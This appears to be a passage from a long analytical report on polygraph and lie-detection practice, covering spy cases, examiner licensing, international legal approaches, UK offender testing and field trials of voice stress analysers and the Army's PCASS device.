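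Nicholson reacted on the polygraph before investigators had proof that he was a spy, and they treated the reaction as a lead to check against other records. The CIA had failed to do this promptly with Ames. But Nicholson's tests came soon after the Ames scandal, when examiners had good reason to be skeptical of a suspect's explanations. It is also impossible to tell from one success how many honest officers failed in the same period.

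Edward Lee Howard's case is more ambiguous. The CIA hired him in 1981 and told him about some of its Soviet sources while training him for a post in Moscow. In 1983, before he became a spy, he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination, and the agency abruptly dismissed him. The examination kept an unsuitable man out of Moscow, but it did so through his admissions, and he had already learned about the sources. Howard grew bitter, contacted the KGB and fled the country in 1985.

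Howard's treachery also made Ames harder to find, because investigators at first blamed Howard for losses that Ames had caused. The KGB encouraged this mistake. The CIA may have been justified in dismissing Howard, but doing so left it with an angry former employee who knew its secrets.

A correct pass can also help an investigation. In 1987 the CIA was considering whether Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard who had admitted a relationship with the KGB, had let Soviet officers into the US embassy in Moscow. He denied it, and polygraph tests supported his denial. By the end of August most of the CIA's team had concluded that his case did not explain the agency's losses.

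### Would-be spies who were deterred

Anyone the polygraph deterred from spying would not appear in case reports, but Ames provided some direct support for the agencies' claim that it deters people. He said he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would face a test the following year. The CIA Inspector General listed Ames's lack of concern about an approaching test among the factors that had lowered his inhibitions.

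A convicted spy has reasons to suggest that someone could have stopped him, so his account deserves some caution. Even if it is true, the prospect of another test did not stop Ames, who kept spying after he passed in 1986 although he expected a more searching test in 1991. The threat of a first test may deter someone who has not yet committed a crime, but passing one can make a spy less afraid of the next.

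The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended random tests with little or no notice, which might preserve more of this uncertainty. It also recommended a fundamental review of the polygraph's place in CIA security, and warned that signs of deception were often useless unless the person tested also made damaging admissions.

### How often spies pass

These cases cannot show how often spies pass polygraphs. Ames's finances exposed him, which is how outsiders know that he passed. The record omits spies who passed and were never caught, as well as those who failed, resigned quietly and never faced charges. Official inquiries also tend to follow the worst disasters. In the National Research Council's example, two of ten spies passed even with the low cut-off, so a few famous spies could have passed a fairly accurate test as well as a worthless one.

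Agencies could use the charts they already have to test whether examiners can identify spies. The Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that defence agencies keep the charts from counterintelligence tests for at least 35 years. An agency with such an archive could mix charts from proven spies with charts from other employees and give them to examiners who did not know whose they were. The test would include few proven spies, and some of the other employees might be undetected spies. But if examiners could not pick out Ames's 1986 charts under those conditions, the FBI's later reading of them would be much less convincing.

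## Licensing, accreditation and standards for examiners

Some CIA examiners blamed the people who ran Aldrich Ames's polygraph tests rather than the test itself, saying the sessions had been too friendly to produce valid charts. Since the 1960s, examiners and state governments have built a system of licences, schools and written standards to prevent such mistakes. An employer or police chief can use this system to tell a trained examiner from an untrained one, but it is much less help in deciding whether a trained examiner can detect lies.

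### How examiners became a profession

Texas passed its Polygraph Examiners Act in 1965 and put the new licensing board in the engineering extension service of a state university, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation Staff Report with Final Results* (2021). The commission periodically reviews whether Texas still needs its agencies and licences. In 1966 examiners founded the American Polygraph Association, which sets rules for its members, publishes a journal and accredits polygraph schools.

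Accreditation matters to schools because it helps their graduates qualify for work. In 2016 one school used the American Polygraph Association's journal to advertise a basic course that ran from February to May and cost $4,795. The association had accredited it, and the Texas licensing department and the American Association of Police Polygraphists had approved it.

Federal examiners train at the National Center for Credibility Assessment, a government school formerly called the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. Its teaching became the standard procedure for federal agencies, set out in a handbook for examiners. The government released the 2001 edition only with heavy redactions, according to the *Polygraph Document Vault*, a collection kept by the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org.

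After qualifying, examiners are supposed to keep up their skills. The American Association of Police Polygraphists expects its members to attend at least one professional seminar a year. Some examiners also send their charts to an independent reviewer. In those cases, according to the American Polygraph Association's public advice, the examinee hears a provisional result at the end of the session and the final result after the review.

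ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards for products and services, has standards for polygraph testing. By 2005 it was using the accuracy thresholds that the American Polygraph Association adopted for its members two years later.

### What a licence requires

Oklahoma's law is typical of what states require. *Polygraph Examiner*, an applicants' guide from the state's police training council (CLEET), lists the conditions. Nobody, including city, county and state employees, may use a polygraph or any other instrument to detect deception without a licence. Applicants must be US citizens, at least 21 years old and of honest character, with no convictions for serious crimes or for lesser ones involving moral turpitude. They need a bachelor's degree, or a high school diploma and five consecutive years of investigative experience. They must then complete an approved polygraph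 course, serve an internship of at least six months and pass the licensing board's examination.

These conditions concern the applicant's background and training, and none requires proof that the polygraph can tell lies from the truth, or that the applicant can detect lies when tested on people whose guilt is already known. The degree does not have to be relevant to the job, as the 1889 Institute, an Oklahoma think tank, complained in CapitolBeatOK's *Time to Stop Licensing Polygraph Examiners, 1889 Institute Says*.

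Some states define polygraph examiners by what they claim to do, and so license them without deciding whether the claim is true. Under the State of Oregon's *Polygraph Examiner* rules, an examiner is someone who "purports to be able to detect deception" with an instrument. The State of Tennessee's *Polygraph Examiner* page has almost the same definition. There is a good reason for this wording, since it also covers frauds, who could otherwise escape regulation by admitting that their machines did nothing.

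Nebraska's licensing law for examiners covers polygraph examiners, voice analysis examiners and anyone else who claims to verify truthfulness, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *LB64* (2019), a bill to amend that law. Polygraph and voice analysis are quite different methods, and a customer cannot learn from the licence whether either one works.

Licensing examinations also test the examiner's competence, not whether the polygraph detects lies. Michigan's is designed to measure "entry-level competency", according to the state licensing bureau's *Polygraph Examiner Examination Information*. A county could similarly test and license water diviners on how they hold a hazel rod without showing that divining finds water. The polygraph has far better evidence behind it than divining does, but that evidence comes from validation studies rather than licensing.

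### State reviews of the licence

In 2020 the Sunset Advisory Commission's staff counted 25 states that licensed polygraph examiners. The American Polygraph Association's *State Licensing Boards & Associations*, updated in March 2024, also lists 25, but one of them is Texas, which stopped licensing examiners in September 2021. Removing Texas leaves 24, though the true number could be slightly different because the list has no entry for Arizona and marks Washington as "unknown". California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania require no licence.

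Texas abolished its licence after an unusually detailed review. The state had 262 licensed examiners and trainees. The licensing department had received 104 complaints about them since taking over the programme in 2009, and had taken formal disciplinary action once. More than 80 per cent of the complaints came from people who had taken a test, most of whom were unhappy with the result.

But the department could investigate a result only if the examinee alleged that the examiner had broken a professional or ethical rule, not just that the result was wrong. The commission's staff thought such a violation was extremely difficult to prove, because the test can produce false positives and examiners can interpret the same reactions differently. A truthful person who failed a properly conducted test therefore had no remedy, even though examinees have most reason to fear this error.

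The staff also found the law badly out of date. Its definition of a polygraph left out sweating, which examiners had been recording for decades. The law also barred licensed examiners from using any newer kind of lie detector, while anyone without a licence could sell and use one.

The commission recommended abolishing the licence, and the legislature agreed, but neither proposed that Texas agencies stop using the polygraph. The staff noted that nearly three-quarters of the examiners were current or retired police officers, whom the state had already vetted. Agencies could judge the rest by their work history and their credentials from the American Polygraph Association and similar bodies. Abolishing the licence therefore left the profession as the main judge of who was qualified.

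Other states have kept their licences despite similar criticism. In Nebraska, a legislative committee reviewed the licence in 2021 and heard from Tom Gorgen, who had received the state's first licence for voice stress analysis in 1981. Gorgen thought the law had been useful but the original reasons for it no longer existed. Ebke quoted him in *Legislative Testimony*, given on behalf of a think tank in support of a bill to abolish the licence. Yet the Nebraska Secretary of State's *Active Private Polygraph Examiner Licensees* (2026) still listed 13 people in July 2026. A resolution in the Legislature that year called for another study, to consider whether the licence was the least restrictive way to protect the public and whether it promoted competition.

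The 1889 Institute wanted Oklahoma to let its licensing board for polygraph examiners expire in 2020. A 2026 law extended the board until July 2031, according to PRIA's *Polygraph Examiners Board; extending sunset date. Effective date. Emergency* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site.

The people who want an occupation licensed usually work in it. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* (2022) examined state reviews of proposals to regulate more than 200 occupations. Occupational and professional associations had prompted at least 83 per cent of the reviews, and consumer advocates 4 per cent. The reviewers mostly advised against licensing. The institute campaigns against occupational licensing, and its figures are not specific to polygraph examiners. But in Texas, too, those who wrote to defend the licence were examiners and the head of a police agency.

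### The case for standards

McCraw (2020), the director of the Texas Department of Public Safety, warned in his letter that without licensing the state would fill up with badly trained and incompetent examiners. He noted that only 41 to 54 per cent of candidates had passed the licensing tests in each of the previous three years. He also wrote that most past presidents of the American Polygraph Association would admit that the association could not act as a regulator.

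Wood (2020), the president of the Texas Association of Polygraph Examiners, told the commission that the association's members had voted unanimously to keep the law, and he offered to pay higher fees for it. He wrote that examiners who tested sex offenders on probation or parole already had voluntary guidelines but often broke them because nobody could enforce them. Coming from the head of the examiners' own association, this is a serious objection to leaving standards to the profession. An examiner who breaks an association's rules may lose his membership, but he has to stop working only if he loses a compulsory licence.

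McCraw's pass rates show that the Texas tests were hard or that many candidates were poorly prepared, but not that the candidates who passed were better at detecting lies than those who failed. To find that out, researchers would have to give both groups the same charts from people known to be lying or truthful, and neither letter cited such a study.

Wood also argued that competition drives out examiners who make wrong calls, and that there would be many more such examiners without minimum standards. But customers seldom learn which calls were wrong. A police force that rejects an honest applicant after a failed test has no reason to check whether he was honest.

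The profession's stronger argument is that standards changed how examinees were treated. When private employers were giving many very short tests, Liddicoat (1985) advised Congress in *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry* that most examiners were not considered fully qualified. To be fully qualified, an examiner needed a degree or long investigative experience, and had to graduate from a polygraph school and pass a competency examination.

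Some states already restricted what examiners could do. A 1985 Georgia law limited each examination to 15 questions, which the examinee had to receive in writing beforehand. The examinee was entitled to a written copy of the results, and nobody else could see them without the examinee's consent. Examiners could not ask about religion, politics, race, union organizing or sex, and people could sue examiners who broke the law. In New Mexico, examiners could lose their licences for asking about similar subjects unless the examinee had agreed in writing.

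These rules protect people whether or not the polygraph works. An employee whom Coors asked about communism and homosexuality would have been much better off under them. In 1985 Congress considered a bill to set uniform national qualifications for examiners, but it eventually banned most private tests instead. For the tests it still allowed, it required examiners to hold a $50,000 bond and any licence the state demanded, according to J. J. Keller's *§801.26 Qualifications of and requirements for examiners* (2025).

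### Examiners who agree and are wrong

Standards can get examiners to follow the same procedure, and training can get them to agree when they read the same chart. Neither makes the test valid, because validity depends on whether the reactions on the chart come from lying.

Suppose one of a shop's two cashiers stole $200. The honest cashier was robbed at gunpoint last year, and her heart races whenever anyone mentions missing cash. The thief believes the shop owed him the money and hardly reacts. Five well-trained examiners separately score the two cashiers' polygraph charts. All five give the honest cashier minus 9, which counts as deceptive, and the thief plus 7, which counts as truthful, so the examiners agree perfectly but are wrong about both people.

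A quality-control reviewer would approve these results, because the reviewer scores the same charts by the same rules. Review is still useful for catching careless readings, badly worded questions and loose sensors. But the CIA's supervisors approved Ames's result in 1986. High agreement between an agency's examiners and reviewers shows that its scoring is consistent, and the agency would need independent evidence of who was lying to show that the scoring is accurate.

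Even consistent procedure is hard to achieve. The National Research Council concluded that each test has significant unique features despite efforts at standardization. Examiners can follow a handbook on where to put the blood pressure cuff, but it is much harder to standardize how suspicious they sound.

### Who decides what is "validated"

The American Polygraph Association's rule that members must use validated techniques addresses accuracy. The association considers a technique validated if it combines a question format built on valid principles with a scoring method that researchers have tested for that format.

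The required accuracy depends on the purpose of the test. The American Polygraph Association's *APA Standards of Practice* (2022) keep the 2007 limits for investigative techniques, which allow at most 20 per cent of results to be inconclusive and require at least 80 per cent of the rest to be correct. Each technique also needs at least two published studies, an original and a replication. A technique that only just met these limits would give a correct result to 64 per cent of the people tested.

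For screening, the association requires only that accuracy be "significantly greater than chance". In statistics, a significant difference is one that luck alone would be unlikely to produce, even if it is small. A technique that was right 55 per cent of the time over 500 examinations would qualify. The Texas review described screening job applicants as the polygraph's main use in government and law enforcement, so the lowest threshold applies to a very common kind of test.

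The association partly makes up for this by advising examiners to follow an unfavourable screening result with further tests that use validated methods. This should clear some of the truthful people who fail at first, but it cannot catch a deceptive person who passes the screening test, because that person is not tested again.

The American Polygraph Association also plays a large part in judging whether a technique meets its thresholds. It published the 2011 review that identified the qualifying techniques, partly from studies in its own journal. It later told members that the resulting list summarized published research and was not itself a standard of practice.

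The American Polygraph Association has tried to improve this research. In 2011, the year of the review, its board approved the *APA Research Standards* (American Polygraph Association, 2011) for work in its publications. The version printed in its journal (American Polygraph Association, 2016) bars lead researchers from supplying data as participants in their own studies and requires them to disclose their funding and financial interests. These rules are sensible, and the first would have excluded some of the studies behind the review's two near-perfect results, because the techniques' owners had taken part in them. But owners may still run studies of their own techniques, provided they disclose their financial interest.

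Drug companies also run trials of their own products, but a government regulator decides whether the results are good enough. Polygraph examiners have no equivalent regulator. A state board could in principle judge the evidence for polygraph testing, but Oklahoma's requirements and the Texas complaints show boards checking examiners' qualifications and conduct instead.

### Research by people with no stake in the result

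The National Research Council thought that agencies should not rely on any lie detector before independent scientists had evaluated it. It expected promoters to offer good results from one group of people as proof that a technique worked in general. Its committee therefore drew up questions for agencies to ask about any new method, none of which can be answered by checking an examiner's diploma. Agencies were to ask how a truthful person could fail the test, how a liar could pass it, what practitioners do to prevent these errors, and whether the test works the same way for everyone.

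The committee recommended that organizations with no stake in the outcome should run a substantial part of federal research on detecting deception. These organizations should not be responsible for catching liars or committed to using a particular technique or training people in it. Outside experts should review their proposals, and they should keep results secret only for specific national security reasons.

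The committee was particularly concerned about the Defense Department's polygraph institute. It praised the institute for submitting reports to peer-reviewed journals and consulting outside academics, but thought these reforms had not gone far enough. The institute's mission was limited to the polygraph, and its researchers worked in an organization that promoted the technique and trained people to use it. They therefore had a conflict of interest whenever a study might cast doubt on the polygraph or favour a rival method.

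The National Research Council thought that agencies using the polygraph should keep studying examiner training and quality control, and that the government should encourage or even require them to give independent scientists old records and help with field studies. The scientists would need this help because the agencies have the charts and control access to the people tested.

The institute is now called the National Center for Credibility Assessment, a name broad enough to include methods other than the polygraph. But it still trains federal polygraph examiners, so it has the same conflict of interest when it studies whether the polygraph works.

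## How other countries use or refuse lie detection

The National Research Council named Israel, Japan and Canada as notable users of the polygraph outside the United States, while Germany's highest criminal court considers the test worthless as evidence. Governments abroad could read the same research as American officials, and some of their police forces started with American machines, so these differences probably come from each country's laws and institutions.

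### Japan

Japan's police adopted Keeler's polygraph in 1953, and Japanese firms were making their own within two years. For decades, examiners supplemented concealed information tests with comparison questions, which they have since dropped. According to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (2019), by researchers at the National Research Institute of Police Science in Tokyo, Japan is the only country whose police use the concealed information test widely. About 100 examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year.

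The suspect must consent. The examiner first asks what the suspect knows about the crime and drops any question whose answer the suspect admits to knowing. In a theft case, the examiner might then ask whether the stolen item was a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch or a ring. Before the test begins, the examiner also asks whether any listed item worries the suspect, since someone who has just bought a watch may react to the word. The examiner presents the items 20 to 30 seconds apart and usually repeats the list three to five times in different orders. Most examinations include four to seven such questions.

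A person who knows nothing about the theft of a ring has about a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to "ring", and about a one in 3,000 chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer on five separate questions. Examiners use a less strict rule, but the test still seldom points to innocent people because repeated matches are unlikely to happen by chance. In laboratory studies, an average of 4.1 per cent of people without the knowledge failed, while 19.4 per cent of those with it passed.

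In one Japanese experiment, 36 police examiners read the charts of 152 volunteers, 80 of whom had committed a mock crime. The examiners judged 20.4 per cent of cases inconclusive. In the others, they correctly identified 86.4 per cent of the guilty volunteers and 94.5 per cent of the innocent ones. If inconclusive cases were equally common in both groups and are counted as errors, the examiners were right in about 72 per cent of all cases.

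Unlike the researchers in these experiments, police investigators often have too few details that the press has not published, so examiners turn to a "searching" test, in which they don't know the right answer. If a woman is missing, for example, the examiner may name several cities and suggest that the police look in the one that drew the largest reaction. This can save time, but the examiner cannot combine the results of several questions without knowing the right answers, so the test offers much weaker protection against chance results.

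Japan has not entirely given up lie detection in favour of testing memory, because examiners also use the format to check a suspect's story. If a man says he found a stolen ring in the road, the examiner may give him a list of other explanations, including that he stole it alone. An innocent man could easily react more to that accusation than to the milder items on the list. The relevant-irrelevant test has long had the same weakness.

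Japan's Supreme Court admitted polygraph results as evidence in 1968, yet trial courts discuss the results in only a few of the 5,000 polygraph cases each year. When they do, lawyers tend to ask whether the defendant could have guessed the crime detail used in the test, or learned it from rumours or the interrogation. Police records can help answer that, but no record can show why a comparison question made someone sweat.

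The researchers who report these results work for the institute that trains Japan's examiners, so they have the same conflict of interest as the Defense Department's school. Their accuracy figures also come from mock crimes, not the 5,000 real cases.

### The United Kingdom

English criminal courts do not admit polygraph evidence. In the 1980s the government abandoned a plan to try polygraph screening at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, where Geoffrey Prime had spied for Moscow. Parliament later allowed compulsory tests for people leaving prison.

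Under the *Offender Management Act 2007*, the government can require certain adults in England and Wales to take polygraph tests as a condition of release. The law first covered people serving at least 12 months for a sexual offence. Examiners mostly ask whether the person has kept to their other release conditions, such as staying away from children. Prosecutors may not use anything the person says in the session, or any bodily reaction, as evidence against them in a criminal trial.

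Under HM Prison and Probation Service's policy *Polygraph Examinations* (2021), officials cannot send someone back to prison for failing a test, but they can do so because of what the person discloses. Police may also investigate a disclosure and bring charges based on what they find.

The policy rests largely on a pilot in the English Midlands that began in April 2009. In an earlier trial, the odds of making a relevant disclosure were 14 times higher among people who took the test, but those people had volunteered, and supervising officers had not returned the forms for about half of them. *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2012) studied compulsory testing with a better design. It compared people released in the Midlands with similar people in two regions without polygraph tests, though the researchers could not assign people to groups at random.

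The researchers telephoned the supervising officers every three months and counted "clinically significant disclosures", which were new pieces of information that changed how officers supervised someone, treated them or assessed the risk they posed.

| | Polygraph regions | Comparison regions |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | 332 | 303 |
| People who made at least one disclosure | 254 (77%) | 155 (51%) |
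| Average disclosures per person | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Average made in polygraph sessions | 1.49 | – |
| Average made in routine supervision | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Average time under supervision | 343 days | 272 days |

On these figures, the odds of making a disclosure were about three times higher in the polygraph regions, far below the 14 times found in the voluntary trial. People in the polygraph regions had also been supervised for longer. They made roughly 2.8 disclosures each per year of supervision, compared with 1.7 in the other regions. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for time under supervision.

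Nearly two-thirds of the disclosures in polygraph sessions came in the interview before the test. Gannon and colleagues concluded that the prospect of a test was enough to prompt them. That is plausible, but people in the comparison regions had no equivalent interview, so the study could not separate the effect of expecting a test from the effect of the interview itself. A long conversation with a second trained officer, without a machine, might have produced some of the same disclosures.

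The supervising officers also knew which group they were in. Those in the polygraph regions may have felt that the researchers expected many disclosures, and some officers needed repeated reminders of what counted as one. According to *An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK*, the journal version of the study, the two groups' disclosures did not appear to differ in seriousness. Each additional disclosure cost £556, counting only the testing.

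The evaluation did not measure whether the charts were right or whether testing reduced reoffending. It suggested that people might be cooperating better as they gained experience of the test, because fewer of them failed, but the failure rate does not appear to have declined steadily. It fell from 28.6 per cent on the first test to 18.2 per cent on the second, then apparently rose to about 23 per cent on the third (19 failures in 84 tests). The evaluation gives the third rate as 9.6 per cent, which appears to be a misprint.

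This was still better evidence of utility than American agencies have published for their screening, because it included a comparison group. The government extended testing of high-risk sexual offenders to all of England and Wales in January 2014. In 2021, after attacks in London at Fishmongers' Hall and in Streatham, it added people convicted of terrorism offences, without a pilot. The Ministry of Justice later reviewed the terrorism tests in *The use and operation of counter-terrorism polygraph examinations* (Keeton, Gerasimov and Pearce, 2023), and HMPPS reports that the additional information from the tests helped officers manage risk. The review was a process evaluation, which mainly describes how a programme runs.

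In June 2026 the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the tests again, so they can now cover, for example, people convicted of murder whom the government considers likely to commit a sexual offence. Some police forces have separately tested people who are only suspected of sexual offences. *An Evaluation of Polygraph Testing by Police*, by Wood, Alleyne and colleagues, examines this practice.

When the government explains the tests to the public, it shifts from claiming that they are useful to claiming that they are accurate. Its *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet*, updated in 2024, calls the polygraph "a highly accurate tool" that detects deception in about 80 to 90 per cent of cases. That figure comes from the American Polygraph Association's own 2011 review, whose averages excluded inconclusive results.

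The factsheet also describes a man who denied having had contact with children and failed the test. The examiner alerted the man's probation officer, who called the police, and they found three young boys at his home. The test seems to have been useful here without any admission, which makes the case stronger than most American success stories. But the government does not say how often such visits found nothing. People who fail can face extra conditions or be ordered to live in supervised housing, so a truthful person may lose some freedom because of a test result alone.

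Better evidence may come from a randomized trial in which the probation service tested high-risk domestic abusers from 2021 to 2025. The government plans to publish the results in 2027.

### Germany

German interest in lie detection is as old as America's. Floren (2025) traces it to the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who used word association to identify criminals, and to German studies published in 1913. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) first ruled on the polygraph in February 1954. It held that the examination violated an accused person's freedom to decide and act, even if the person consented, because it drew on bodily reactions that nobody can control. The court did not consider how well the test worked.

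Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1977), cited the German decision and adopted the same rule for both police inquiries and trials. Under this rule, even a perfectly accurate lie detector would be unacceptable.

The German court abandoned that position on 17 December 1998. After hearing from scientific experts, the BGH held that a voluntary test breached neither the constitution nor the ban on improper interrogation methods. It still excluded the evidence, now as "completely unsuitable", a ground on which German judges may refuse to hear evidence. The court found that the comparison question test had no adequate scientific basis. It also rejected the concealed information test, at least at the trial stage, because by then defendants have learned the details of the case from the investigation.

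That last objection is about timing, and Japanese examiners avoid much of it by testing suspects during the investigation and asking what they already know. The German ruling therefore contradicts Japanese practice less directly than it seems to.

German judges have since kept to the 1998 position. The case note *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel* covers a later ruling in which the court said its basic objections would stand even if a test had slight value as evidence. In July 2018 the BGH (2018) took one sentence to dismiss another complaint about a polygraph examination. Family courts have been less strict. In 2013 an appeals court in Dresden accepted the polygraph as a way for a parent suspected of abuse to clear himself.

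### India

Indian police used the polygraph alongside narcoanalysis and brain mapping. In narcoanalysis, a doctor injects a sedative and investigators question the drugged suspect. In brain mapping, they record electrical activity in the brain while the suspect hears or sees details of the crime. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo any of the three tests.

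The main argument was about the constitutional right not to be "a witness against himself". The police can take a suspect's fingerprints by force, and the state argued that a polygraph chart was the same kind of physical evidence. The court disagreed, because an examiner uses the chart to infer what the suspect knows, which makes it more like testimony. It also held that compelled tests violated personal liberty, even when the police wanted them only to help an investigation.

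Suspects may still agree to a test, but they must have access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate. The result is not evidence, but if a voluntary test leads the police to a weapon, a court can admit the weapon as evidence. India's Supreme Court applied *Selvi* again in June 2025, when it reversed a lower court that had accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on all the accused in one case.

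These rules depend on consent being voluntary. A suspect in custody may reasonably fear that refusing will look like guilt, and a magistrate who asks a few questions cannot easily tell whether the police pressured the suspect beforehand.

### Five briefer cases

In *R. v. Béland* (1987), Canada's Supreme Court excluded polygraph evidence because admitting it would break long-standing rules against using outside evidence to bolster a witness's testimony. The majority said that the test's errors alone would not have justified excluding it. Canadian police still use the polygraph in interrogations, and in 2000 the same court allowed a confession that had followed a failed test.

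Israeli criminal courts also exclude polygraph results, though police use the test in investigations and civil courts can accept the results if both sides agree. Belgium passed a law in 2020 that allows voluntary tests in criminal investigations and lets courts use the results only to support other evidence. In Australia, the New South Wales Lie Detectors Act 1983 bans tests for purposes such as employment and insurance, and bars the results from court.

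In Mexico, a 2009 law required police officers to pass a set of vetting examinations that included a polygraph screening test. The authorities have examined hundreds of thousands of people.

### Why countries differ

| | Main official use | Results in criminal trials |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Suspects, with consent | Admissible but rare |
| England and Wales | Some released offenders, by compulsion | Excluded |
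| Germany | Little | Excluded |
| India | Suspects, with consent | Excluded, but not evidence found through a voluntary test |
| Canada | Suspects, with consent | Excluded, but not confessions |
| Israel | Suspects, with consent | Excluded |
| Belgium | Criminal investigations, with consent | Supporting evidence only |
| New South Wales | Little | Excluded |
| Mexico | Police officers, by compulsion | Not the purpose of vetting |

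Rules of evidence explain *Béland* well, since the Canadian judges relied on them and set aside the question of accuracy. They explain less elsewhere. If the main worry were that a machine would overawe a jury, countries without American-style juries should be more relaxed about lie detection. Japan is more relaxed, but Germany is not. A rule about trials also can't explain what the police do before a trial, as Canada and Israel show.

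India bans compelled tests because of the right against self-incrimination. Germany's 1954 ruling rested on a similar concern for the accused, but Germany later dropped that reasoning and kept the ban. England compels people to take the test despite its long-standing right to silence. Parliament addressed this conflict by barring the answers from criminal trials, so people cannot be convicted on their own words, though they can still be returned to prison.

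Who employs the examiners seems to affect what the tests are used for. British examiners are probation officers, who ask about supervision. Japan's police have long recruited examiners with psychology degrees, who test whether suspects recognize details of a crime. American examiners often worked for companies and security agencies, which mainly wanted screening tests. But Japanese examiners also worked for the police when they still used comparison questions, so their employer cannot be the only reason they stopped using them.

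Labour law affects lie detector testing at work but hardly affects its use in trials. New South Wales and the Canadian province of Ontario protect employees from lie detector tests, as the United States has done for most private-sector employees since 1988. In Mexico, by contrast, police officers who fail the vetting have little protection, because the constitution bars dismissed officers from returning to their jobs even when a court finds the dismissal unjustified.

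American help makes it easier for other countries to start a polygraph programme, but it does not determine what the programme becomes. Britain's examiners train with a provider accredited by the American Polygraph Association, and the United States supplied Mexico with polygraph equipment and training as part of its security aid. However, Japan began with Keeler's machine and ended up with a method that few Americans use. Britain declined to use the polygraph to screen staff at GCHQ, even though it worked closely with American intelligence.

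Nine jurisdictions are too few to choose between five explanations, especially when most countries fit more than one. The cases are also not independent, because Austria's judges borrowed from Germany's, and the Indian court discussed both *Scheffer* and *Béland* before deciding. Countries with a famous ruling or a large programme are also easier to notice than those where the police never took up the polygraph.

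Changes within one country are more informative, because most of its institutions stay the same. Germany's court completely changed its reasons between 1954 and 1998, but the result for defendants stayed the same. Comparing only the outcomes would miss this change, which matters because better evidence of accuracy could have altered the second ruling but not the first.

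## Field trials of newer lie detectors for people

While courts and governments argued about the polygraph, companies and agencies introduced lie detectors meant to be quicker, cheaper or less dependent on a trained examiner. Most buyers began using them before anyone had independently tested them on the kinds of people they were designed for.

### Voice stress analysis

Makers of voice stress analysers say that speech normally contains microtremors, vibrations too low for people to hear, and that stress suppresses them. Their software checks whether these microtremors are missing. One of the earliest devices, the Psychological Stress Evaluator, dates from 1971. The National Research Council's *Behavioral Tools and Techniques* (2010), part of a workshop summary, explains that police liked such products because they were cheap and small, needed no sensors on the suspect, took less training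 than a polygraph and could analyse recordings.

The theory behind voice stress analysis is weaker than the polygraph's. A polygraph at least records real changes in sweating and blood pressure. Physiologists have found microtremors of the right frequency in arm muscles, but not in the vocal tract or the voice.

By 2008, more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies were using the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), according to its manufacturer. Equipment and training cost an average of $11,500, so the agencies had spent about $16 million in total. A rival, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), cost up to $20,000. These figures come from *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), an article from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, on a study the institute had funded.

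In that study, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues interviewed 319 men in an Oklahoma jail within a day of their arrest. They asked about recent use of marijuana, cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP, then tested the men's urine to see who had lied, so they did not have to rely on confessions. Unlike volunteers in a mock crime, the men had something to hide. Officials from both manufacturers approved the questions and the test format, so they could not easily blame the procedure afterwards.

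| | Deceptive answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LVA | 21% | 5% |
| CVSA | 8% | 10% |
| Average | 15% | 8.5% |

CVSA flagged truthful answers slightly more often than lies. LVA did somewhat better but still missed about four lies in five. Only about 45 of the men lied about their drug use, so chance may explain part of the difference between the products. Experts and novices also disagreed about how to read the output. *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting*, the full report, gives correlations between their readings of 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the drug.

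The researchers had told the men that a computer would detect deceptive answers, and this seems to have made the men more honest. Only 14 per cent lied, compared with 40 per cent in an earlier survey conducted without the software at the same jail. The earlier survey questioned different men and took four times as long, so the comparison is imperfect, but such a large gap fits the experiments with fake lie detectors. The effect may fade if suspects learn that the software does not work. The National Institute of Justice also mentioned reports of false confessions in investigations that had used voice analysis.

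Buyers responded to the evidence in different ways. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried voice analysis for three years and spent £2.4 million before deciding it was not useful, according to *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019). American intelligence agencies mostly avoided it. Many police forces kept it, including some whose officers doubted the results but thought the device helped in interrogations.

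### The Army's handheld device

The Pentagon had used voice stress analysers too. It withdrew them after asking its polygraph school, then called the Defense Academy for Credibility Assessment, to summarize the research. Donald Krapohl of the academy told the National Research Council workshop that the findings were "rather scary" to officials. Soldiers still wanted a way to screen people, so the Pentagon commissioned a replacement they could learn to use in about a week.

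The result was the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS), a handheld computer with two sensors for skin conductance and one for blood flow in a finger. An interpreter asks about 20 questions, such as "Are you a member of the Taliban?" The screen shows green for truthful, red for deceptive or yellow for undecided. In 2008 the Army bought 94 devices, at $7,500 each according to Fox News, and began sending them to Afghanistan. It planned to screen local police officers, interpreters and people seeking access to bases. James Clapper, then the Pentagon's head of intelligence, had signed a memo forbidding their use on US personnel, according to *You're a LIAR!* (2008), which reprints part of an MSNBC report.

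The Army did test PCASS first, but only in the United States. In two experiments, recently trained soldiers examined army trainees, some of whom had planted a fake bomb. In the third, run by the research company Battelle, retired police officers examined local people about the theft of a ring. Together the three gave these results:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 guilty people | 75 | 23 | 11 |
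| 117 innocent people | 19 | 20 | 78 |

PCASS was right in about 84 per cent of cases when yellow results are left out, and in 68 per cent when they count as errors. Krapohl defended leaving them out by saying that operators would retest those people within a day or two. But Pentagon decision-makers saw only the higher figures. Schneier (2008), in *Pentagon May Issue Pocket Lie Detectors to Afghan Soldiers*, quotes MSNBC's finding that a presentation sent up the chain of command listed accuracy as 82 to 90 per cent. With yellow results included, accuracy in the three tests was 63 to 79 per cent.

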